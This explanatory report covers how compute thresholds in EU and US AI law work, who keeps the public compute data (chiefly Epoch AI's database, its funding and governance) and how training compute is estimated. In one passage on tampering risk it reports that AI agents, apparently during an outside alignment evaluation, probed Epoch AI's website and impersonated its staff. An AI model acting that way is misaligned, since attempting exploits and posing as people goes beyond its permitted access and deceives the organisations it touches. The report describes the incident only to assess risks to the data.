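# Who keeps the data on AI training compute that laws rely on, and how it could be governed

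## What is training compute, and why do laws use it to draw lines?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois use it to decide which models fall under their rules for the most powerful AI. When a model's training compute passes a fixed number, called a compute threshold, its developer takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's dangers and reporting serious incidents.

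Most developers do not publish their models' training compute. OpenAI published it for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, but withheld it for GPT-4 in 2023, and other leading developers now do the same. Legislators and researchers therefore use a few shared datasets that cover many developers' models. They most often use the one from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that estimates the figures developers do not disclose. Regulators also rely on what developers tell them. Whether a threshold works in practice therefore depends partly on who gathers these figures, how good they are, and who could distort them.

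### What the number counts

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps as the model processes its data, and each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Most of these are floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Each one is a FLOP, the usual unit of training compute.

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures how many operations a piece of hardware can perform each second. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of such thresholds, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. One chip running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A slower chip would take longer to reach the same total, but only the total matters for a compute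 threshold.

The thresholds in this field run from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Ten thousand A100s at full rated speed would reach 10^23 in about nine hours, 10^25 in a little over five weeks and 10^26 in about a year. Real training runs take longer because chips do not sustain their rated speed. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by OpenAI's figure, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, relies on Epoch AI to identify the first model above 10^26 as Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

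People disagree about which operations belong in the total. Developers first pre-train a model in one very large run on general data. They then refine it with methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Their reasons are that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total, and that other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a regulator would have to keep remeasuring it.

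Legislators instead chose broader definitions. A recital of the EU AI Act counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning together. California's definition, in the codified text that Counsel Stack publishes, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 1 percent figure is also out of date, since developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. The broader legal definitions make compute harder for outsiders to estimate, because companies disclose even less about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than about pre-training.

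### Thresholds in law and in draft

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to notify the federal government of any model above that threshold, including planned ones. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, a month before Grok 3 came out. No one had yet released a model above the threshold, but the figure remains in state law.

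The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A developer can contest this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still contains the 10^25 figure.

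The EU uses a lower line, 10^23, to decide whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reported that the European Commission set this line in guidelines issued in July 2025, and that a model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Freshfields points out in *EU AI Act unpacked 27* that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

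| Rule | Threshold | Status | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties apply since August 2025 | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Non-binding guidance of July 2025 | Documentation and transparency duties for general-purpose models |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Transparency reports, safety frameworks, incident reports |
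| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | State law, with amendments of March 2026 | Largely the same duties as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | State law, with effect from January 2027 | The same core duties, plus a third-party audit from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (US House) | 10^26 operations | Discussion draft of June 2026; not law | Safety frameworks, third-party audits, incident reports |

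Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows that the three state laws follow one template. All of them define a frontier model by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement, which starts on 1 January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California's definition of a frontier developer also includes a company that has begun training a model and intends to exceed the threshold, so a developer may have to know how much compute a training run will use before it finishes.

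The sponsors of the federal draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the same framework. It keeps the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. By September the bill had only been referred to House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress passed it, states could no longer impose new duties of their own on developers in the areas it covers. The section-by-section summary (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ones at issue.

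### Why legislators chose compute

A legislator who wants to regulate dangerous models needs a way to identify them, but danger is hard to measure. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available stand-in for it when a regulator must decide which models deserve a closer look.

Heim and Koessler's central claim is that training compute tracks risk, but only indirectly and loosely, and they call it a "very crude proxy." Researchers have found in experiments that as developers use more compute to train a model, its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls in a fairly regular way. These patterns are known as scaling laws. A model with lower loss tends to do better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and its failures matter more because more people will use it and rely on it. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these relationships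 is imperfect. Abilities can appear suddenly even when loss falls smoothly, and how much harm an ability leads to depends on who is trying to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

The practical advantages are easier to defend. A developer can calculate the compute of a planned run from the model's design and the amount of data, and has its own reasons to do so, since a leading run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A rule based on compute can therefore apply before the model exists, while tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is one to test. The timing matters because some precautions, such as guarding the parameters against theft, are of little use if they begin only after training is over.

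Training compute also costs little to measure and yields a single number, whereas test scores come in many kinds and the tests go out of date. A developer might also tune a model to score just below a legal limit on a test while losing little real ability, but cutting training compute makes the model worse if methods stay the same. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so the link between a fixed threshold and a given level of capability weakens over time. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion, though the effect on the threshold is the same.

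Training runs that use more compute generally cost more, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 run about $7 million. They assume cheap chip rental and leave out salaries and all earlier experiments, so the actual cost is higher. Few start-ups or university groups could afford it. This protection weakens over time because, by their figures, the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. Smaller companies will later be able to afford runs above a threshold that only the richest could cross in 2024.

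US lawmakers use compute to identify which models their laws cover, but they rely mostly on financial thresholds to spare small firms. California and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add a spending test, defining a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years.

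### A first filter

Heim and Koessler say plainly that compute is not a measure of risk, since some models above a threshold will be harmless and some below it will be dangerous. They want the threshold to serve as an initial filter that separates the few models that deserve scrutiny from the many that almost certainly do not. Closer study of those few would then determine what safeguards their developers must adopt. The easier a quantity is to measure, the worse it tends to track risk, so a crude measure should trigger only light or provisional duties, and burdensome restrictions should wait for better evidence. Harms such as biased hiring decisions or copyright infringement do not depend on the size of a training run, and Heim and Koessler would leave them to rules that ignore compute.

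Existing law mostly fits this description. The EU's duties above 10^25 begin with notification and evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but not just because it crossed 10^26. The suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and longer only on a written finding.

Heim and Koessler's scheme does not capture one difference between the European and American laws, because their paper predates the American state laws. The European line creates a presumption that a developer can rebut. The American statutes make the line part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition and one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 falls inside it, whatever their capabilities. An error in the compute figure matters more under the American statutes, because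 the developer cannot later argue about the model's capability.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that these definitions have no strong technical basis. Heim and Koessler partly agree, accepting that nobody knows at what level of compute serious danger begins and that a threshold may be too low or too high. But that uncertainty is a stronger argument against any particular number than against having a filter. It also makes the supply of data more important, because legislators who cannot derive the right number from theory have to look at actual models.

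### What the data must do

Data on training compute have four jobs to do for a threshold, and the jobs call for different kinds of data.

Legislators need to know how much compute existing models used before they choose a threshold. Rough figures are enough if they cover many models, because the candidate thresholds usually differ by a factor of ten. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission raised its threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 floating-point operations in a working paper to 10^23 in the final guidelines.

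**Counting the models.** A regulator has to know how many models and companies a compute threshold covers, now and in a few years, to judge its own workload and the burden on industry. Epoch AI has projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Errors in individual compute estimates may partly cancel out in such a count, but models missing from the dataset make it too low.

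An average doesn't help a regulator check a particular model. Suppose an outside estimate puts a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and could be off by a factor of three in either direction. The true figure is between about 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26, so the model is above the European line but may or may not be above the American one. Only the developer's own records can settle such a case, so the regulator needs either access to them or some way to test what the developer reports.

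**Showing when the line should move** takes a series of figures gathered in the same way for years, and evidence on what models at each level of compute can do and what they cost to train. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review its threshold at least every two years, but would allow the department only to raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

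## Who keeps the public data on training compute, and who pays for it?

Legislators who want a long, consistent series of training compute figures have essentially one source, Epoch AI's public database of AI models. The database goes back to 1950 and is, by Epoch's own account, the largest of its kind. It records who built each model and when and, where Epoch has the figures, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute.

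### From a volunteer project to 3,731 models

In 2021 a group of volunteers began gathering data on hundreds of machine learning models, as Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* recounts. They published their analysis in 2022 as *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and the paper's success led them to found Epoch AI. The paper was still Epoch AI's most cited in 2025, according to the organization's director, Jaime Sevilla, in *What is Epoch?* (Epoch AI, 2025).

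Epoch AI later opened a public hub for the data, with just over 800 notable models and just over 180 large-scale ones (those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP). Its *Changelog* dates the launch to June 2024. The database had 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, and 3,731 by late November, according to its *Records*.

Much of the apparent growth comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts. The larger totals include non-notable models that its staff came across in other research, such as their work on AI for biology. The late November total includes 1,128 notable models, which is the better figure to compare with the 800 from 2024.

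Only 1,429 of the 3,731 records (38 percent) include training compute, the figure needed to apply a compute threshold. Epoch AI flags 521 models as having used, or possibly having used, at least 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models.

### Which models get in

Epoch AI records a model only if reliable documentation shows that it exists, it learns from data, and someone has trained it. The first condition matters most for regulation. If a company trains a model, uses it only in-house and never mentions it publicly, Epoch AI has nothing to record, even though the model may well be above a legal threshold.

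Epoch AI then marks some models as notable, and many published charts show only those. A model can qualify by setting a state-of-the-art result, having more than a million monthly users, being historically important, costing a lot to train or drawing many citations. Staff can also add others at their discretion. Epoch AI sets the citation threshold at 1,000 on the database's main page but at 5,000 in the documentation, and it defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute in one place but in the top five in another. The largest models probably qualify as notable under any version, but a yearly count of notable models could change depending on the definition.

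The cost test becomes stricter as the industry spends more. A model passes if its training compute cost at least $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Heim and Koessler estimate that a model just above the European threshold costs about $7 million. Such a model could fail the test once the most expensive model costs more than $700 million, though it might still qualify through its users or its results.

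When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers to record the version that used the most compute. This suits anyone looking for the largest models, but it can undercount the models a law covers, because several versions may each exceed the threshold.

Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models every week through Google's search service, and staff add others by hand. It aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that staff add entries almost daily but may leave out a compute estimate until they have time to work on it. The data for recent months is therefore incomplete, and a legislator who uses it to count the models above a threshold will tend to undercount them.

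Anyone who spots a mistake or a missing model can email Epoch AI, whose staff decide what to change. The published changelog covers the documentation and layout but not individual figures, so users have to compare saved copies of the database to see how the estimate for a model has changed.

### One source behind many charts

Policymakers often consult the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* uses Epoch AI's dataset of notable models to show where leading models come from and what it takes to build them. Stanford HAI warns that the models are selected by hand, so the dataset is "not a census."

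That warning applies to one of the survey's main findings. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that industry produced more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025. Two of Epoch AI's tests for notability, a high training cost and a million monthly users, favor companies over universities. Part of that share may therefore reflect how Epoch AI chooses models.

The survey's policy chapter also uses Epoch AI's data on large clusters of AI chips. Stanford HAI uses the data to show that Europe and Central Asia went from 3 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2018 to 44 in 2025. A government using the survey to compare itself with other countries would therefore be relying on the same organization's data for both models and hardware.

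Our World in Data, a website that charts global trends, has several pages built on the database:

- Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* separates the compute figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated.
- Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) sorts models by field, such as language or vision.
- Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) uses Epoch AI's research on training costs.
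- Our World in Data's *Tracking Compute-Intensive AI Models*, which the data platform Baselight republishes, covers models above 10^23 FLOP. It is a copy of a copy.

Our World in Data credits Epoch AI on its charts and describes how it processes the data. It standardizes country names, converts units and calculates derived figures, but does not make its own estimates of any model's compute. If Epoch AI has a figure wrong, the chart will be wrong too, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

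People on both sides of the argument about thresholds have worked with the database. The Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the legal definitions, relies on it, and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the defence of thresholds discussed earlier, helped to build it. Owen and Rahman, in *Acknowledgements*, credit Heim with helping to collect the data and list him among those whose earlier documents became the guide to estimating compute. Because of this overlap, a skeptical legislator may struggle to find an expert who has worked with other data, though the overlap is not a sign of error.

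There are other collections, such as the *Models Table*, a list of large language models kept by Alan Thompson, who runs the website LifeArchitect.ai. It has an open version and a paid one. Owen and Rahman list it among the places where Epoch AI found models, so it is not wholly separate from the database. They also thank the creators of a Stanford map of AI models, a leaderboard of Chinese language models, and OpenAI's early analysis *AI and compute*.

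Sevilla wrote in 2025 that he knew of no other organization in Epoch AI's niche. The closest comparisons he named were Our World in Data, the AI Index and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The first two take their figures on notable models from Epoch AI. Compute estimates are much harder to duplicate than a list of models, because someone has to work through the evidence for each estimate. No second organization appears to do this on a similar scale.

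### Who pays

Epoch AI publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its nine listed grants since June 2022 add up to $47.8 million, about 96 percent of the total value of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. Almost half of that money came in one general grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The next largest grant was $8.5 million in April 2025.

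The other donors gave much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in two grants in 2026, and the investor Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks, gave $165,000 over two years to track AI models used in biology.

Coefficient Giving is worried about AI's dangers. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists the first grant, of $1.96 million, under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence." A critic of AI regulation could reasonably ask whether this concern has influenced the data. There is no sign that the funder has altered any compute figure, and Epoch AI attaches notes to many records so that others can check its reasoning. The funder's clearest power is over whether the work continues and on what scale.

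Donors also influence which subjects get attention. Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million in March 2026 specifically for a public tracker of data centers. No listed grant is for the model database as a whole, so it presumably relies on general funds. As a result, outsiders can't tell what the database costs to run, which any government would need to know before paying for it or replacing it.

Epoch AI also does paid work. Its list of collaborations and consultations includes the following:

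| Organization | Years | Work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024/25 and 2026 | Creating the FrontierMath mathematics test; later, a data audit and a tool to check answers to open problems |
| Google DeepMind | 2024/25 to 2026 | A joint report, model evaluations and a test of its AI mathematics assistant |
| xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| Anthropic | 2024 | A small pilot for a new test |
| EU AI Office | 2026 | Technical consultations |
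| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2024/25 | Consultations |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 2025 | Analysis of generations of AI chips |
| Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs, part of an investment firm | 2025/26 | Consultations |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities, an investor | 2025 | Research on trends in reinforcement learning |

Epoch AI works for four companies whose models' training compute it estimates, and for the European office that oversees general-purpose models. Most of the listed work for the companies tests what models can do rather than estimating their training compute. Income from this work still helps fund the database indirectly. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that Epoch AI charges at least as much as industry consultants and uses the profits mainly to subsidize its public data work and independent reports.

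The influence a company could gain this way depends on its share of Epoch AI's income. Outsiders cannot work out that share because the list gives no amounts for paid work and may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. Coefficient Giving's large grants probably make it easier for Epoch AI to cope with losing a company's business, but they also make Epoch AI depend heavily on one funder.

Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This gives it a financial stake in the industry it measures. The conflict is more serious for its forecasts than for its database, because a widely read forecast of AI spending might move a share price, while one model's compute estimate is unlikely to.

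### Who runs it, and under what rules

Epoch AI is a private nonprofit with tax-exempt status in the United States, according to its page *Our Funding*. Its page *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists 23 staff and what appears to be a board of four: Sevilla, María de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. De la Lama is both chief operating officer and a board member, according to her profile, *María de la Lama*. If these four are the board, Sevilla and de la Lama, who run the organization, hold half the seats.

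Epoch AI sets its own rules on independence. Its *For press* calls it a "nonadvocacy" group, and Epoch AI says it neither lobbies nor recommends policies. Before taking on a paid project, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It prefers work it can release publicly but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Sevilla has acknowledged one lapse, in which Epoch AI told FrontierMath contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked.

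Staying out of policy is harder when legislators have few other sources of data. Epoch AI gives the example of estimating how many developers a compute threshold would cover, then pointing out that the threshold would have to rise to keep that number small, which it does not regard as a recommendation. A legislator who wants a narrow law and has no other estimate may still treat it as one, so the quality of the estimate matters more than the neutrality of its wording.

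### What happens if the keeper stops

Epoch AI has already lost one of the sources it used to find models for the database. Papers With Code was a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and ranked models by their test results. Its owner, Meta, which also owns Facebook and develops large models, closed it on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*.

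The data from Papers With Code stayed public after Meta stopped maintaining the site. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) explains that the old address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that a frozen archive of the data remains. CodeSOTA offers itself as a replacement, so it has a reason to stress the loss, but the online education company Coursera also reports that the site closed and its data stayed public. An engineer at Hugging Face, posting as nielz_r, has since tried to revive the site. *Reviving Papers with Code* describes using AI agents to read papers and build the rankings automatically.

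Epoch AI's database kept growing after the closure because the group had other ways to find models. Losing Epoch AI would be more serious, because the organizations that republish its compute figures have no comparable source to switch to. Epoch AI seems well funded after the October 2026 grant, so it may be more likely to give the database less attention over time than to close suddenly. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that the group changes its focus "fairly often" as AI develops. He also noted that its associate director and three other employees had left to start a company, a large loss for a group of this size. The *Epoch impact report 2025* describes two new projects that track chip clusters and data centers, which draw on the same small staff.

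Epoch AI publishes its database under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy, share and adapt the data if they credit the source. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) offers the whole database as a single file, updated daily. If Epoch AI closed or started charging for access, anyone with a copy could keep using and publishing it. The notes on individual records would survive too, so a successor could see how Epoch AI arrived at many of its figures.

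The licence does not require anyone to add new models, revise old estimates or answer emails about mistakes. Without that work, a copy soon becomes useless for setting a threshold, because the newest models are usually the ones that matter. A copy saved in January 2025 would have shown no released model above 10^26 FLOP, since Grok 3 came out the following month.

Copies can also become outdated or confusing while the original is sound. A version of Our World in Data's chart of training costs saved in September 2025 used data last updated in June 2024. DataHub's *All AI Models*, another copy, puts the database at about 21,000 entries, more than five times Epoch AI's own count. A legislator who relies on a copy needs to know when someone made it and what they changed.

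Someone could also tamper with the original. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI agents had probed its website and impersonated its staff. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October that involved a company called Trajectory Labs, and states that the agents accessed no private data. Its *Publications* adds that the attempts took place during an outside evaluation of AI alignment, a test of whether AI systems behave as people intend.

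The database is already public, so a leak would do little damage. A false entry could do more, because Our World in Data and others would copy it into their own charts. Impersonation is a particular concern because Epoch AI takes corrections by email and relies on staff to judge them. Epoch AI did not report any change to its data. If someone did alter a figure, comparing the database with dated copies held by other organizations would help reveal the change.

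## How is training compute estimated when a developer does not publish it?

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure into its database. Otherwise, its staff estimate the figure by counting the arithmetic operations that training required, calculating how many the chips could have done during the training period, or working backwards from the model's test scores. They prefer to count the operations, but this requires details that the most secretive developers withhold.

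The estimates cover the final training run, which produced the released model, and leave out the experiments before it. For example, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop it when the experiments are included.

It is less clear how much fine-tuning the estimates include. Epoch AI's list of database fields defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, but its estimation guide puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. That column is filled in for only 260 of the 3,731 models, so many estimates probably cover little beyond pre-training.

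### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training it predicts the next token again and again. For most language models, a short formula gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition that involve each parameter in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. The other four come from the backward pass, when the training software works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on the layer's input. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. Changing the parameters afterwards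 adds little, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens.

Researchers still use the same factor of 6, for example in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for predicting how models improve with scale. If a developer trains a model on the same text twice, the text's tokens count twice.

The formula is less exact for some designs, because not every parameter is used in arithmetic. Epoch AI illustrates this with the original transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models now follow. It had 213 million parameters and was trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, but a count of each layer's operations gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, because looking up a table entry takes no arithmetic.

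A much larger error is possible with a mixture-of-experts model. Large parts of such a model are divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula should therefore count only the parameters used for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times too high and well above the European threshold of 10^25.

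Anyone who has a model's code can instead measure its operations with software called a profiler, as *ScAn-Bench* did. Epoch AI advises caution because it found that profilers can miscount some operations and miss others. Outsiders can rarely use this method on closed models because they don't have the code.

### Counting chips and hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

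Peak speed is the rate on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilization is the share of that rate that the chips achieve in practice. Utilization is always below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and because developers cannot divide the work among them perfectly. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. An outsider who assumes 40 percent will therefore usually overestimate training compute by at most a third or underestimate it by at most a fifth.

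That error is modest but hard to avoid, because Epoch AI has the most useful measure of utilization for only 63 of its 3,731 models. This is the main reason its staff prefer to count operations when they can.

For example, OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes 30 percent utilization and multiplies these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

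The calculation also depends on how precisely the chips stored each number. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and OpenAI did not say which precision it used. Epoch AI's staff assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company training a model in 2020 would probably have chosen them. For NVIDIA's newer H100 chip, a wrong guess would double or halve the estimate, because NVIDIA rates the chip at 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Operations of either kind count equally towards the total, even though the chip performs 8-bit ones faster.

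When a developer reveals nothing about its hardware, researchers have to look for outside evidence. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI relied on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another group's estimate. It concluded that the training run probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low figures gives 3.6 million chip-days and multiplying the two high ones gives 16.5 million, a range much wider than the uncertainty about utilization.

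### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, for anyone to try both methods. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token.

Meta reports in its public description of the model that training used H100 chips, a type of GPU, for a total of 30.84 million GPU-hours. That is equivalent to 16,384 chips running for about 78 days. Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, so each chip's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s.

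| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the operations | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Convert the chip time | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds | 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds |
| Find the output at peak speed | 1.11 × 10^11 × 989 trillion FLOP/s | 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Find the utilization that makes the methods agree | 3.79 × 10^25 ÷ 1.10 × 10^26 | 34.5 percent |

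The count of operations matches the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reports, though Meta may well have used the same formula. The implied utilization of 34.5 percent is within the typical range but below the 38 to 43 percent in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. An outsider who used the 41 percent utilization that Meta gives for its main 16,384-chip setup would estimate 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 19 percent more than the count of operations.

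Two details in the documents can explain most of this gap. One is attention, the part of the model that relates each token to others in the same text. The simple formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, which grows quickly as texts get longer. NVIDIA uses 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for training the model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9 percent more than the formula gives. With that figure, the total rises to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the implied utilization to about 38 percent.

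The other is lost time. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, many of them from faulty chips, and reports that useful training filled more than 90 percent of the time. If the GPU-hours include the lost time, 41 percent utilization while the system was running would average about 37 percent or slightly more overall. The two methods would then agree to within a few percent.

Mistakes in copying the inputs can change an estimate more than these refinements do. The same description gives a total of 39.3 million GPU-hours for three models of different sizes, and using that total for the largest model alone would raise the hardware estimate by 27 percent. It also rounds the training data to "15T+" tokens, and using 15 trillion would lower the count of operations by about 4 percent. Meta's paper mentions a later stage of training on long texts, with about 800 billion tokens. If the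 15.6 trillion tokens do not include these, the simple count is also about 5 percent too low.

Meta supplied all the inputs, so the agreement shows that its figures are consistent with one another but not that they are true. Still, a developer that wanted to misstate its compute would have to adjust several published numbers to match. Epoch AI made the same comparison for an earlier Meta model, Llama 2-70B, and got 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from the operation count, a difference of about 9 percent.

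### What the confidence labels mean

Few developers publish as much as Meta did. Epoch AI gives most of its records one of three confidence labels to show how far users can trust them. Since June 2024, each label has stood for a 90 percent confidence interval, meaning a range that Epoch AI's staff expect to contain the true figure nine times out of ten.

| Label | Range | Interval around an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Typical evidence |
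|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | 1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 | The developer reports the figure, or utilization is the only guess |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 | Another important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | 1 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 | Chips and training time are themselves educated guesses |

About one in ten Confident records should therefore be wrong by more than a factor of three. Readers could easily miss this because Epoch AI describes these records on the database's main page simply as "accurate within a factor of 3x."

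Epoch AI's staff choose a confidence label for each estimate by asking which inputs they had to assume and how far off each assumption could be. For MedBERT, a medical language model, they knew that the developers had used one V100 chip for a week. They did not know the number format or whether the developers had used the chip's specialized circuits, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI gives this as an example of how an entry can drop from Confident to Likely.

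A label covers a model's parameter count, training data size and compute, and it reflects whichever is least certain. A model with a published compute figure could therefore have a poor label because nobody knows how much data went into it. Epoch AI notes that compute is usually the least certain of the three, so this should not happen often. A user who needs one particular figure should read the notes on the record as well as the label.

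Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its hardware, so the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is based on second-hand reports of which chips the company used and for how long. Epoch AI estimates that training took 90 to 100 days (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

The estimate depends heavily on the number of chips. Many people believe that OpenAI used A100s. If so, at 30 to 50 percent utilization, it would have needed between about 16,000 and 27,000 of them to reach 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Online commenters have suggested both 10,000 and 20,000. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 chips would have performed about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, and 20,000 would have performed about 2.0 × 10^25.

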